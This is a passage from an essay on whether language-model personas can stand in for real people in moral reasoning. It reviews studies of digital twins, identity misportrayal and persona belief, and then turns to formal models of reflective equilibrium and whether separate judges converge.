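The largest test of digital twins is *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025). Its participants were Americans who had already spent almost two and a half hours, on average, answering 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, finances and background. The researchers gave GPT-4.1 one person's answers at a time and had it take part as that person in 19 new studies, on subjects from creativity and privacy to politics and fairness. The real people took part in the same studies, so the researchers could compare each twin with the person it simulated on 164 outcomes.

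A twin's accuracy was 100% minus the distance between its answer and the person's, as a percentage of the scale's range. If the person chose 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin chose 4, the twin was off by one step out of six, for an accuracy of 83%. The twins averaged 75%, but random answers scored 63%, and personas with only demographic facts did about as well as the twins. In the study by Park and colleagues, interviews did produce more accurate simulations than demographic facts, so the value of a richer description depends on the material and the task.

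Accuracy of this kind can miss whether a twin correctly predicts that you would answer higher than your neighbour. To measure that, Peng and colleagues calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers on each outcome. The average was only about 0.2, but the correlation was positive for 157 of the 164 outcomes. The extra material did help here. On one measure of how far people felt a lack of control, the correlation was 0.11 for twins based on demographic facts and 0.56 for the full twins, although accuracy rose only from 89% to 91%.

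The twins also have an advantage over conventional methods because they need no earlier answers to the new question. To reach the same average correlation with a standard machine-learning program, a researcher would first need to run the actual study on about 180 people.

The twins were less impressive as a sample of the public. On average, their mean answer was 0.35 standard deviations from the real mean, about the error you would expect from asking ten random people. Their answers also varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The full twins did better on this than demographic personas, but the simulated population was still too uniform, even with detailed information about 500 answers.

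The twins were more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for those with moderate politics and moderate religious attendance. They were also more accurate on social questions and personality than on politics. A panel of twins would therefore be least reliable about poorer people and people at either end of the political or religious range, who may well disagree most with everyone else about a moral question.

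### Speaking as outsiders do

These comparisons all use countable survey answers. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) examined the simulated voices' free-form responses.

Simulated voices can misrepresent real groups because of the text that models learn from. People seldom state their race, gender or disability when they write online, so the text contains little that connects what people write with who they are. When a text mentions "a blind person", the writer may well be sighted. A model asked to speak as a blind person will therefore draw on a lot of writing about blind people by sighted people.

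To test this, the researchers recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age, disability, and combinations of race and gender. Some people answered questions as themselves. Others answered as a member of a group they did not belong to, such as a White participant writing as a Black person. Four models, including GPT-4, wrote 100 answers for each identity. The researchers represented the meaning or wording of each answer numerically, then used six measures to check whether a model's answers were closer to those of group members or of outsiders imitating them.

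One question was what it is like to belong to the group in American society today. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons for each identity. The simulated White person was significantly closer to the outsiders' imitations in 23 of them, the person with impaired vision in 18, and the non-binary person in 16. Two questions on topics where identity is relevant but doesn't settle the answer, such as views on immigration, gave 48 comparisons. The non-binary person was closer to the outsiders' imitations in 32 of these, and the person with impaired vision and the member of Generation Z in 27 each. The effect did not appear when the models judged whether a message was offensive, a task in which identity made little difference to anyone's answer.

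Wang and colleagues suggest that White people top this list because White Americans, who regard their own race as the norm, rarely mention it, so much of the writing that mentions whiteness comes from other people. Non-binary people and people with impaired vision are in the same position because others discuss them so often.

GPT-4 made this error when asked about immigration. Speaking as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A sighted person asked to imagine being blind might well start with the missing sense, but a blind person asked about immigration has no particular reason to mention it.

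People spoke for others in this way long before language models existed. Wang and colleagues mention that relatives and carers who speak for autistic people may press for medical treatment, while autistic people prefer accommodations and less stigma. These relatives and carers are sincere and often well informed, but they put forward different priorities.

Wang and colleagues also found flattening, which they attribute to the way models learn. Training rewards a model for giving high probability to the words that come next, and they argue that this encourages it to produce the most common answer and drop the rest. This part of their argument is less convincing. If 60% of the texts by women on a subject express one view and 40% express another, the standard training penalty is lowest when the model also splits 60 to 40, so a model that followed its training perfectly would keep the minority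 view. Post-training probably accounts for more of the flattening, as the comparisons by Sorensen and colleagues suggest. The training text may also contribute, if some members of a group write much less than others. Wang and colleagues limit their claims to training on online text and make none about training on human feedback.

Two changes helped but did not remove the problem. For Black men and Black women, replacing the label with a name such as Darnell Pierre often brought the answers closer to those of group members, presumably because texts carry their authors' names more often than their authors' race. This can't work for blind or non-binary people, because a name doesn't signal either identity. Raising the temperature made the answers more varied. The models date from 2023, so the exact counts are weak evidence about current ones, but a newer model trained on the same kind of writing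 has the same shortage of text that identifies its author.

### Caricatures in a moral discussion

Someone who wants a wide reflective equilibrium has to consider the best arguments against their own view. If a model gives them a caricature of an opponent, they may become more confident without having met the real objection. Suppose a simulated nurse objects to reallocating ventilators only because she can't bear to abandon a patient. A committee can sympathise and then point to the number of lives at stake. It would find it harder to answer a nurse who argues that 48 hours is too short a time to judge whether a patient is recovering. In Zohny's debates the simulated nurse did ask for a longer trial, so personas can raise the harder objection, but it is risky to rely on the label "nurse" alone to produce it.

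Exaggerated gaps also change what people think they are arguing about. When real support is 55% in one profession and 45% in the other, nearly half of the doctors agree with most of the nurses, so the committee has good reason to look for considerations that divide people within each profession. If the simulation shows 90% and 10% instead, the dispute looks like a disagreement between the professions, and the committee may seek a compromise between them that neither needs.

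Dissenters within a group are the people a simulation most easily leaves out. If only 10% of simulated nurses object to reallocation instead of 45%, the chance that a panel with five nurses includes an objector falls from 95% to 41%. Without an objector, the other panel members can treat "nurses support this" as a fact about nursing. A nurse who objects has done the same work and seen the same patients as the supporters, so her presence makes the panel ask which of the supporters' reasons come from that experience and which don't.

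Shrunken gaps instead hide real differences. If a simulated panel on economic inequality placed Black and White Americans within 5 points of each other, its audience would have no reason to ask why the real groups differ by 20. Reversed gaps assign arguments to the wrong people. In a discussion of pensions, the models that confused Catholics with atheists would tend to have the atheist argue against the government's responsibility for retirement income and the Catholic argue for it. The audience would hear both positions, but anyone who used Catholic teaching, or the lack of it, to explain them would be explaining the opposite of the real difference between the groups.

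A panel meant only to supply arguments can avoid some of this misrepresentation by leaving out demographic labels. Wang and colleagues recommend describing voices by their behaviour or political orientation when the aim is only to cover more possible responses. A designer who wants the panel to include distrust of hospitals can ask for a person who distrusts them after a relative's misdiagnosis, without specifying that the person is Black or poor. The audience then has to judge the argument on its merits, and isn't misled about which groups believe it.

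## Can a simulated voice supply a considered judgment?

If a simulated nurse's answers closely matched those of real nurses, a hospital committee could use it to learn what nurses think about reallocating ventilators. But reflective equilibrium starts from considered judgments, and a close match wouldn't settle whether the simulated nurse's verdict is one. That depends partly on whose judgments the method needs, which philosophers dispute even when everyone involved is human.

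### Whose principles and whose judgments?

Alice Baderin (2017), in *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?*, asks three things about any version of the method: who supplies the principles, who supplies the judgments, and who revises them when they conflict. (By judgments she means verdicts on particular cases.)

Norman Daniels and T. M. Scanlon, two philosophers who developed Rawls's method, give all three tasks to one person. Jonathan Wolff and Avner de-Shalit wanted to share the tasks with others. For their book *Disadvantage* (2007), they interviewed disadvantaged people and professionals who work with them, and set out to revise their theory in light of the interviewees' views. David Miller takes principles from public opinion but gives less weight to the public's verdicts on cases. In an early paper, Rawls suggested looking to many people's verdicts on cases, and Baderin defends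 a version of that approach.

| Account | Principles | Judgments about cases | Revising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniels, Scanlon | One philosopher | The same philosopher | The same philosopher |
| Wolff and de-Shalit | Philosopher and public | Philosopher and public | Philosopher, perhaps with the public |
| Miller | Public | Philosopher | Philosopher |
| Early Rawls, Baderin | Philosopher | Public | Philosopher |

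Baderin thinks Wolff and de-Shalit expect too much of the public, since most people don't hold anything as structured as a moral principle, and what they say in general often conflicts with what they say about particular cases. In an experiment by Freiman and Nichols, people rejected the principle that someone can deserve extra rewards for a lucky talent. But when they read about particular people who performed differently only because of natural talent, they tended to say that the more talented deserved more. Wolff and de-Shalit added only one item to their list of what people need, the ability to communicate in the local language, and mostly fitted the interviewees' answers into existing categories.

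A philosopher who reflects alone may mistake the outlook of her profession for moral insight. A conviction shared by people with very different lives has probably survived more challenges than one that only she holds. So Baderin has the public judge the cases and leaves the rest to the philosopher.

A simulated voice could be considered for any place in the table. It can easily fill the principles column, because a principle is a proposal for others to test and a model can write dozens. Whether it could do the revising depends on what revising involves. The philosopher Michael DePaul describes a conservative version of the method, in which a person's initial judgments and the strength of each are fixed at the start, and the person then only has to remove the inconsistencies. Knight (2006), in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, quotes DePaul's remark that "perhaps a machine" could do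 this. DePaul and Knight both prefer a radical version, in which an argument or an experience can lead someone to abandon even a firm conviction. The initial strengths don't determine that outcome, so the person has to go through the reflection to find out. Neuman thinks language models might support a computational form of wide reflective equilibrium, but warns that they may write polished reconciliations where people still disagree, or retreat to abstractions that leave open whose interests must give way.

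The judgments column raises the hardest problems for a simulated voice.

### Does a persona hold a view?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that in reflective equilibrium, judgments are views the person reflecting actually holds, and principles are meant to capture that person's outlook. If nobody holds the simulated nurse's view, there is no outlook for a principle to capture.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) gives an influential reason to think that nobody holds the judgments a simulated voice expresses. It compares a chatbot to a performer in improvised theatre. The model continues the text in whatever way fits the character so far, and the character can seem to have beliefs and aims. The paper argues that the underlying program has none and that there is no authentic voice behind the characters.

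Their example is the game of twenty questions. You ask a chatbot to think of an object and try to guess it by asking yes-or-no questions. When you give up, it names an object that fits all its answers. If you regenerate that reply, it may name a different object that fits equally well, so it can't have settled on one at the start. A simulated nurse's reasons might work the same way. If you asked it ten times why it voted to allow reallocation, you could get several explanations that are all consistent with the vote but didn't lead to it.

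Many current models write private notes before they answer, and a model that does this can settle on an object. Shanahan and colleagues also say that their account is about models before post-training, and that the line between the program and its characters may start to blur afterwards. Shanahan's later *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024) goes further and suggests that a longer life and a persistent memory could narrow the gap between role play and the real thing.

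We can measure whether a persona gives the same answer twice. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, had 15 models answer a 30-item moral questionnaire, on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times as each of 100 personas. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the standard deviation of a persona's repeated answers to a question averaged about 0.01 points, compared with about 0.3 for the least stable models. The standard deviation between different personas' average answers was much larger, at 0.7 to 1.0 points depending on the model.

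That looks like a set of characters who know their own minds, but the researchers used a temperature of 0.1, which makes any model look firmer than it is. If $p_k$ is the probability of rating $k$ at a temperature of 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

$$p_k(T) = \frac{p_k^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

A model that gives one rating 55% of the time and another 45% of the time at a temperature of 1 will give the first 88% of the time at a temperature of 0.1. The prompt also required the rating before the reasoning, so the written reasons could not have produced the ratings.

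A person who holds a view also tends to stand by it under mild pressure and to draw conclusions from it. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for both signs in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* They gave Llama 3.3 70B, an open model, the personas of ten historical figures, such as Charles Darwin, and five typical people of past eras. They then inserted, as the model's own statement, a false claim that the character would have believed, such as Darwin's claim that an invisible "aether" carries light waves. Next, they challenged the model with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree."

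Even after training on 300 answers written in character, the model defended these false claims only 14% of the time, compared with 65% for true claims the character would also accept. It often abandoned the claim while still speaking as the character. About a third of the time, it drew conclusions consistent with the false claim. Personas that existed only in the prompt, as most panel members do, defended the claims even less often. The team also trained a simple classifier to recognise true statements from the model's internal activity. On a scale where 0 is typical of false statements and 1 of true ones, the in-character training raised the score of the character's false beliefs by only 0.05.

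More intensive training had a larger effect. After extensive training on a short statement of each character's outlook, the model defended that character's false beliefs 62% of the time, and the internal measure rose by 0.12. So a paragraph of description is not enough to make a character more committed to what it says, but extensive training can.

The experiment tested factual claims, and the results may differ for moral ones. The model's training text reflects a consensus that there is no aether, but no comparable consensus on ventilators. Expert disagreement is also a better reason to drop a claim about physics than a claim about duty. The classifier may be responding to how plausible a statement sounds rather than to anything like belief. Still, the experiment shows that a persona can state a view fluently while the rest of the model's behaviour gives little sign of it.

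### Characters as real patterns

In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) reply that a character can have beliefs even if the model that produces it has none. They draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that something has beliefs if treating it as a believer is the best way to predict what it does. We can predict a chatbot's behavior well from what its character seems to believe and want, but not feasibly from its billions of internal calculations.

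This could count too many things as believers, so they compare chatbot characters with two other cases. In the film *Cast Away*, a stranded man befriends a volleyball called Wilson. Assigning beliefs to Wilson doesn't help predict anything, since the ball moves only when something pushes it. In a game of Dungeons & Dragons, a player called Roberta acts the part of a Ruthless Queen. The Queen's beliefs do help predict what happens next, but so do Roberta's beliefs about the Queen, and only Roberta's explain what happens when someone interrupts the game to discuss the rules. The minds of the two players explain everything without adding minds for their two characters, so the Queen has no mind of her own. They argue that a chatbot's character differs from Wilson because it answers back, which lets two users test the same prediction about it. They argue that it also differs from the Queen because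 the underlying model has no coherent psychology apart from its characters, and so can't fill Roberta's role.

They offer this as a plausible case and don't try to show that Dennett is right. Even if he is, the simulated nurse is a harder case than the ordinary chatbot, because a persona prompt may only lead the Assistant to play a part. The models that Lu and colleagues studied, for example, played a lawyer but still called themselves an AI. If the Assistant's apparent beliefs predict everything the nurse says, including when it will give way, then the nurse is in the Queen's position. Intensive character training might change that by making the character more than a part the Assistant plays.

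Other philosophers set the standard for belief higher or lower. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) explains that, for representationalists, a belief is an internal state that represents something and plays the right role in what the system does, usually in combination with desires. The paper lists unstable outputs among the unsolved problems for attributing beliefs to language models. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025) defends attributing mental states such as beliefs to language models when we understand those states undemandingly, much as we do for animals. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, David Chalmers prefers to say that the models have quasi-beliefs. Berger and Dung (2026) explain in *Mask or Mind?* that a system has a quasi-belief if we can usefully interpret its behaviour as that of a believer, whether or not it really is one. They add that behaviour alone will rarely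 settle whether a system is really a believer, because good role play resembles real belief.

If we grant that the nurse has a quasi-belief about ventilators, it would easily pass some of Rawls's tests for a considered judgment, because a simulated voice is never tired or frightened and gains nothing from the outcome. But those tests are supposed to remove distortions from a person's sense of right and wrong, and passing them doesn't show that a voice has such a sense. A calculator, which has no sense of right and wrong, would pass them too. Rawls also requires a desire to reach the right decision or, in the weaker form that Knight quotes, at least no desire not to. A simulated voice may meet the weaker condition, but a designer can easily make it fail by telling the persona to defend its position whatever the others say.

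On Baderin's account, the philosopher doing the reflecting can use verdicts that other people hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a difficulty for her account, because the public's verdicts don't adjust to the philosopher's principles as the method requires. But real people do hold those verdicts, and the verdicts are valuable partly because those people have led varied lives. A simulated verdict has that value only if it accurately reports what some group of real people think. In that case, any considered judgment belongs to those people, and the simulated voice is a way of finding out about it.

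### Verdicts that follow from a theory

Baderin favors asking the public mainly because most people have no theory to protect. Case judgments are meant to test principles, and they can't do so if they come from those principles. Philosophers know which answer helps which theory, and some have built careers on one. She cites Huebner and Hauser, who found that the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's verdicts on cases of self-sacrifice followed her principles in a problematic way. Someone who has absorbed a principle can also see what it implies without noticing that they are using it, so avoiding its conscious use isn't enough.

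She borrows a comparison from Christopher Hitchcock. In some experiments, scientists have independent coders classify the observations, so that people who know or care which result the team hopes for can't influence the data. The public can play the same role as these coders for moral theories.

A persona that a designer has told to follow a moral theory is the opposite of an independent coder. Lee and colleagues, for example, told their model to reason strictly within one theory at a time. Suppose the Kantian persona condemned pushing the man in front of the trolley, and someone offered this as support for Kant. If moral theories can be true or false, as Baderin assumes, we can write down how much a verdict $J$ should change the odds that a theory $T$ is right:

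$$\frac{P(T\mid J)}{P(\text{not }T\mid J)} = \frac{P(T)}{P(\text{not }T)} \times \frac{P(J\mid T)}{P(J\mid \text{not }T)}.$$

If thoughtful people would condemn the push with probability 0.8 when the theory is right and 0.4 when it is wrong, their condemnation doubles the odds that the theory is right. The Kantian persona would condemn the push in either case, because its designer instructed it to reason that way. The last fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change, and they wouldn't change even if the persona agreed with Kant on all 657 of the team's dilemmas.

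Theory personas can still help with the test if someone else does the judging. Suppose a consequentialist persona recommends taking a ventilator from a recovering patient because two others would survive. A committee member who finds this abhorrent now has a judgment of her own that counts against consequentialism, and she might never have considered the case without the persona. She should check that the theory does imply this recommendation, since the consequentialist persona's estimates in Zohny's debates changed when the panel changed.

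Even when the persona is an ordinary nurse with no assigned theory, the model has been trained on a great deal of moral philosophy, including the standard cases and what each theory implies about them. Its developers may also have trained it on principles. Neuman describes one such method, Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a list of principles. If the list includes respect for autonomy, the model's verdicts in favour of autonomy are poor evidence for that principle, even when they come from a nurse persona that doesn't mention it. Nobody seems to have measured how much this training affects a persona's verdicts on cases, but a philosopher who wants independent coders has reason to ask people instead.

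### Daniels's independence constraint

Daniels worried about a related circularity. In wide reflective equilibrium, a principle gains support from judgments and from background theories, such as theories of free will or of what a person is. The theories add support only if they don't depend on the same judgments.

In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, you are convinced that nobody should be very badly off, which supports a principle of justice to that effect. You then claim further support from two theories, one that nobody should be badly off except through their own genuine choice, and another that nobody is responsible for their choices. Together they imply your principle. But if you accept the second theory only because you are convinced that nobody should be very badly off, you have counted one conviction twice. Daniels's independence constraint rules this out by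 requiring that the judgments supporting the background theories be different from those supporting the principle.

Some philosophers think the constraint is harmful or unnecessary. D. W. Haslett objected that it encourages people to hold back some judgments to present later as independent support. Knight replies that it can't, because any judgment that supports the principle is barred from supporting the background theory, no matter when someone introduces the judgment. DePaul thinks that anyone who invented background theories to suit their judgments wouldn't be following the method anyway. That may be true of people who do this deliberately, but people also do it without noticing.

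A simulated panel could produce circular support for a principle without anyone intending it. Suppose a simulated nurse objects to removing a ventilator, a simulated philosopher proposes a principle against abandoning patients, and a simulated psychologist explains that trust in doctors depends on such a principle. The committee then has a judgment, a principle and a background theory that seem to support one another, but if all three come from one model that is already biased against withdrawing treatment, their agreement may reflect that bias. A panel can therefore violate both Baderin's requirement that a principle not produce the judgments that test it and Daniels's requirement that one set of judgments not support a principle twice. Changing the personas' names and professions won't fix this. The committee would need to get at least one of the three from outside the model, for example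 by asking real nurses about the case or looking up research on trust.

### Where an argument comes from

None of this affects an argument that people can assess for themselves. Philosophers distinguish between how someone discovers an idea and what justifies it. If a chemist dreams of a molecule's structure and then confirms it in the laboratory, the dream gave her the idea, but the laboratory results justify it.

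Baderin applies this distinction to reflective equilibrium, which can describe either how we arrive at moral theories or how we justify them. Her restriction to judgments about cases concerns justification. She allows that many other forms of public opinion can be a creative or imaginative resource for philosophers, and the same reasoning covers simulated voices. A committee can ask whether the longer trial proposed by Zohny's simulated nurse would give doctors better information, and the answer doesn't depend on whether the persona believed in the proposal.

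This help is especially valuable in wide reflective equilibrium, where an argument can suggest a new principle that needs arguments of its own. Knight adds that people shouldn't have to choose among complete theories but may combine the parts they find most convincing, and that the theory that fits them best may be one nobody has yet proposed. A model could draft such hybrids and look for cases where they have implausible implications. Personas that follow a moral theory are well suited to finding these cases, since a committed opponent tends to find objections that a sympathetic reader would miss.

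But much of what people say in moral discussions also relies on their experience. A simulated nurse might write, "I have seen patients recover on the fourth day." If a real nurse says this, her experience is some evidence that it happens. The simulated nurse has seen no patients, so its sentence only resembles testimony and is at best a hint to look for medical data. A conclusion may follow from this premise, but the committee still needs a reason to accept the premise.

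Experience can also change a moral view without supplying an argument. Knight gives the example of a white middle-class man who watches a film about the daily lives of Black working-class women. Even if the film contains no philosophy, it can properly influence his judgments by showing him what his own life has not. A simulated voice might do the same in a few minutes, but only if, like the film, it portrays those lives accurately. Wang and colleagues found that simulated voices often describe a group as outsiders imagine it. A man who listens to such a voice may mistake his own assumptions for the women's views and become more confident in them.

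### What each job requires

A simulated voice can supply arguments without having considered judgments of its own, because its listeners make those judgments. It can do so even if it is only playing a role and a moral theory dictates everything it says, provided that the listeners know this and don't treat its verdicts as support for the theory.

If a simulated voice is to serve as evidence of what people think, it has to reflect the considered judgments of real people. Matching an opinion poll is not enough, because a poll includes answers from people who misread the question or have a stake in the result. Baderin suggests removing participants who haven't understood a case, and checking whether answers follow social class in a way that suggests self-interest. A researcher could apply these checks to the real nurses whose answers are used to build a simulated nurse, but can't usefully apply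 them to the simulated nurse. Baderin also says that when a new principle raises a new case in the middle of a discussion, it is a time to ask the public again. This is when researchers will be most tempted to simulate the answers instead. Until people have answered, nobody can tell whether the simulated answers are right, so researchers can use them to work out what to ask people but not as a substitute for asking.

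A simulated voice would need a considered judgment of its own to take part as a deliberator, and there is currently little evidence that a prompted persona has one. The case could become stronger for characters with intensive training and lasting memories, which might defend a view across many conversations and give it up only for good reasons. But even those characters would not be independent judges of principles that their developers had trained into them. If a committee member reflects on a simulated nurse's verdict and comes to agree with it, the considered judgment is hers, and it counts once, however many simulated voices expressed it.

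## Can many voices reach reflective equilibrium without a single judge?

Suppose every simulated voice on a hospital panel did have a considered judgment about ventilators. The nurse would still accept taking a ventilator from one patient to give it to another, and the Catholic bioethicist would still refuse. A person drawn to both judgments can decide which to give up, but nobody on the panel holds both. The panel therefore has no single judge, meaning one deliberator who holds all the judgments and decides which to revise when they conflict.

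### Three ways for a group to be in equilibrium

Each member of a group might reach their own equilibrium. A Kantian and a consequentialist can each bring their own principles and judgments into agreement and still disagree with each other about every patient in the hospital. Or the members might all share one equilibrium, with the same principles and judgments.

Rawls described a state between these two in *Political Liberalism* (1993), where he asked how a society can be stable when reasonable citizens hold incompatible religious and moral doctrines. He answered that they could all accept one political conception of justice, covering only society's basic institutions, and each find support for it in their own doctrine. A Catholic might support freedom of worship because forced faith is worthless, and an atheist because governments are poor judges of religion. *Overlapping consensus in pluralist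 societies* (Lohse, 2024) sets out Rawls's terms. A citizen's equilibrium is wide if they have carefully considered their fellow citizens' views and arguments, general if the citizens accept the same political conception, and full if it is both wide and general. Rawls preferred this kind of agreement to a compromise between opposing interests, which may collapse when one side gains power.

In the first ventilator debate, four personas voted for rule 2 and gave different reasons, which looks a little like Rawls's idea. But full reflective equilibrium requires the rule to fit every citizen's other beliefs, and a vote doesn't show that it does.

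In any of these three states, each member of the group is a separate judge. If a million citizens are in full reflective equilibrium, each has made their own views coherent, but the society has no further set of judgments that it revises as a whole.

### A formal model of reflective equilibrium

To find out whether separate judges would end up agreeing, philosophers have begun to simulate them. (These simulations use simple programs, not language models.) Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021), in *Making Reflective Equlibrium Precise*, turned Rawls's method into a model that a computer can run. The topic is a fixed list of sentences, with arguments that show which sentences follow from which. An agent has commitments $C$, the sentences she currently accepts, and a theory $T$, a set of principles from the same list. If $C_0$ stands for the commitments she started with, her position gets the score

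$$Z(C,T\mid C_0)=\alpha_A\,A(C,T)+\alpha_S\,S(T)+\alpha_F\,F(C\mid C_0).$$

The three weights $\alpha_A$, $\alpha_S$ and $\alpha_F$ add up to 1 and determine how much each part matters.

$A$ is account, or how well the theory fits the commitments. It falls when the theory contradicts a commitment or fails to imply one, and falls less when the theory implies something the agent hasn't accepted. $S$ is systematicity, which is high when a few principles imply many sentences. $F$ is faithfulness to the starting commitments. It falls when the agent drops or denies one of them, but not when she adds new ones.

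Each part equals $1-x^2$, where $x$ measures how far the position falls short. For account and faithfulness, $x$ is the total penalty divided by the number of sentences in the topic (a sentence and its negation count as one). A contradicted or missing commitment adds 1 to the penalty, and an implication that the agent hasn't accepted adds 0.3. For systematicity, $x$ is the number of principles minus one, divided by the number of sentences in the theory's content, which includes the principles. Because $x$ is squared, the value falls faster as $x$ grows.

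The agent improves her score by alternating between two steps. She keeps her commitments fixed and picks the theory that gives the highest score, then keeps that theory fixed and picks the commitments that give the highest score. She stops when neither step changes anything. No step can lower the score and there are only finitely many positions, so the process always ends. In a test with 500 random sets of starting commitments, the process reached the highest possible score 95% of the time.

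The highest score doesn't guarantee a perfect fit between theory and commitments, so Beisbart and colleagues also define a stricter state, in which the score is as high as possible and the theory implies all of the agent's commitments and nothing else. They call this a full equilibrium state, but "strict equilibrium" avoids confusion with Rawls's term.

The model leaves out how firmly the agent holds each commitment. Someone may be certain that pushing a man in front of a trolley is wrong and only fairly sure that diverting the trolley is right, but the model penalizes giving up either one equally. Beisbart and colleagues say such differences would be easy to add.

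### Which trolley judgment has to go?

Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, illustrates the model with four sentences based on Judith Jarvis Thomson's work on trolley cases:

- $s_1$: It is wrong for a judge to have an innocent person framed and executed, even if this would stop rioters from killing five hostages.
- $s_2$: A bystander may divert a trolley so that it kills one person instead of five.
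- $s_3$: A bystander must not push a man off a bridge into the trolley's path to save five people.
- $s_4$: A person must let five people die if saving them requires killing someone.

The agent starts out accepting the first three. The principle $s_4$ implies $s_1$ and $s_3$ but contradicts $s_2$, since diverting the trolley kills someone. Freivogel gives account a weight of 0.55, systematicity 0.35 and faithfulness 0.10. With these weights, the agent adopts $s_4$ as her theory, because one principle that covers two of her three judgments scores better than any alternative. She then changes her commitments to fit the theory by accepting $s_4$ and denying $s_2$, so she now believes that the bystander must let the trolley kill five people.

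Her theory fits her commitments perfectly and has only one principle, so account and systematicity are both 1. She has denied one starting commitment in a topic of four sentences, so faithfulness is $1-(1/4)^2$, or 0.9375. The total is $0.55+0.35+0.10\times0.9375$, or about 0.994.

She could instead have kept all three judgments by making them her theory. They imply one further sentence, that $s_4$ is false, and if she accepts that too, account and faithfulness are both 1. But this theory is little more than a list, with three principles covering four sentences, so its systematicity is only $1-(2/4)^2$, or 0.75.

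| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score with weights 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | Score with weights 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt $s_4$ and deny $s_2$ | 1 | 1 | 0.9375 | 0.9938 | 0.9725 |
| Keep $s_1$, $s_2$ and $s_3$ as a list | 1 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.9125 | 0.9750 |

The last column uses another set of weights from Freivogel's simulations, with which the agent narrowly keeps $s_2$. Giving up $s_2$ gains 0.25 in systematicity and loses 0.0625 in faithfulness, so keeping the list is better than adopting $s_4$ only if faithfulness has more than four times the weight of systematicity. Two people could start with the same three judgments, agree on every fact and argument in this example, and still disagree about the trolley because one of them cares more about a simple theory.

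A better principle would settle the matter. Suppose someone proposes "save the greater number, unless doing so uses a person merely as a means," and that this implies all three starting judgments. A theory with only this principle fits those judgments perfectly and requires the agent to give up nothing, so it scores 1 whatever the weights. A person or program can propose this principle without believing it.

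### Do separate judges converge?

Critics have objected since the 1970s that people who start with different judgments may reach different equilibria. If the method can justify opposite conclusions, they argue, it justifies too much. Freivogel tested whether different starting points lead to different equilibria by generating 13,000 random sets of arguments about seven sentences with no content. Each set was given to two agents with different random starting commitments, and neither agent learned of the other's views.

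About half of the 26,000 runs led to at least one strict equilibrium, and Freivogel analysed only those. In 77% of them, the agent could reach only one strict equilibrium. In the rest, ties between equally good options led to more than one. In an example of a tie from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent starts with five judgments. One principle implies three of them, and a rival principle implies the other two and one of the first three. The principles contradict each other and score equally well, so the program picks one at random.

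Two agents who considered the same arguments from different starting points agreed much less often. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs in which each agent had only one possible endpoint, and the endpoints were the same in 27% of them.

The agents did become more alike, however. The share of pairs with compatible positions, meaning that someone could accept both without contradiction, rose from 7% at the start to 31% at the end. Part of this rise comes from agents removing contradictions from their own views, because a position that contradicts itself counts as incompatible with every other. But the average similarity between positions, compared sentence by sentence on a scale from 0 to 1, also rose from 0.46 to 0.57.

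The amount of agreement depended on the weights:

| Weights: account, systematicity, faithfulness | Pairs with the same endpoint | Compatible pairs at the start | Compatible pairs at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 34% | 18% | 57% |
| 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 27% | 7% | 31% |
| 0.46, 0.10, 0.44 | 15% | 13% | 23% |

The starting figures differ because each row includes only runs that reached strict equilibrium with those weights. Freivogel suggests that systematicity produces much of the agreement. Few theories are both simple and rich in implications, so agents with different starting points tend towards the same ones. With the weights in the last row, which favour faithfulness over systematicity, average similarity rose only from 0.54 to 0.55.

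Freivogel also tested the most extreme form of the objection, that the method can justify anything. For each of 30 sets of arguments, he ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting positions. In a typical set, 870 of these positions led to a strict equilibrium, and they reached only 22 different ones. But in every set, each sentence was part of at least one equilibrium and its negation was part of another. So the method excluded most combinations of views, but no single view.

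*Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) uses a different model and reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. The agents in this model consider cases one at a time, as philosophers do with thought experiments. Each agent's rule consists of a typical case and a limit on how much other cases may differ from it. If a new case conflicts with the rule, the agent can ignore its intuition about the case, set the case aside, change the typical case or change the limit.

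For example, suppose two doctors share a rule about when a hospital may give one patient's ventilator to another. Their typical case has four features: the family agrees, the patient is unlikely to recover, another patient needs the machine, and the first patient has already had a week on it. They allow reallocation if at most one of these features is missing. Now they consider a patient who is unlikely to recover and whose machine someone else needs. The family objects, and the patient has had only three days on the machine. Two features are missing, so the case falls outside their rule, yet both doctors feel that reallocation would be acceptable.

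One doctor changes the typical case to one in which the family doesn't agree. The other keeps the family's agreement and drops the requirement of a week. The changes are equally small, and both rules now allow the new case. But the doctors will disagree about a patient who has had a week on the machine, is likely to recover, and has a family that objects. The first doctor's rule allows reallocation, because that case differs from her new typical case in only one feature, while the second doctor's rule forbids it.

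In the simulations, groups of ten agents classified cases with five such features. The rules allowed 128 possible equilibria (excluding those that accept or reject every case), so two agents who picked one at random would agree less than 1% of the time. Each agent was guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in the model, but when the agents started with different rules, a group of ten ended in close to ten different equilibria on average.

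Agents who all started with the same rule did better, but they still tended to diverge. They diverged more when they had intuitions about more cases, because every conflict between an intuition and the rule forced another choice. Groups often ended in only a few equilibria if the agents also had the same habits for resolving conflicts, ranking of the features, number of intuitions and order of cases, but even then they didn't always converge. Most of the agents' final rules did not substantially overlap.

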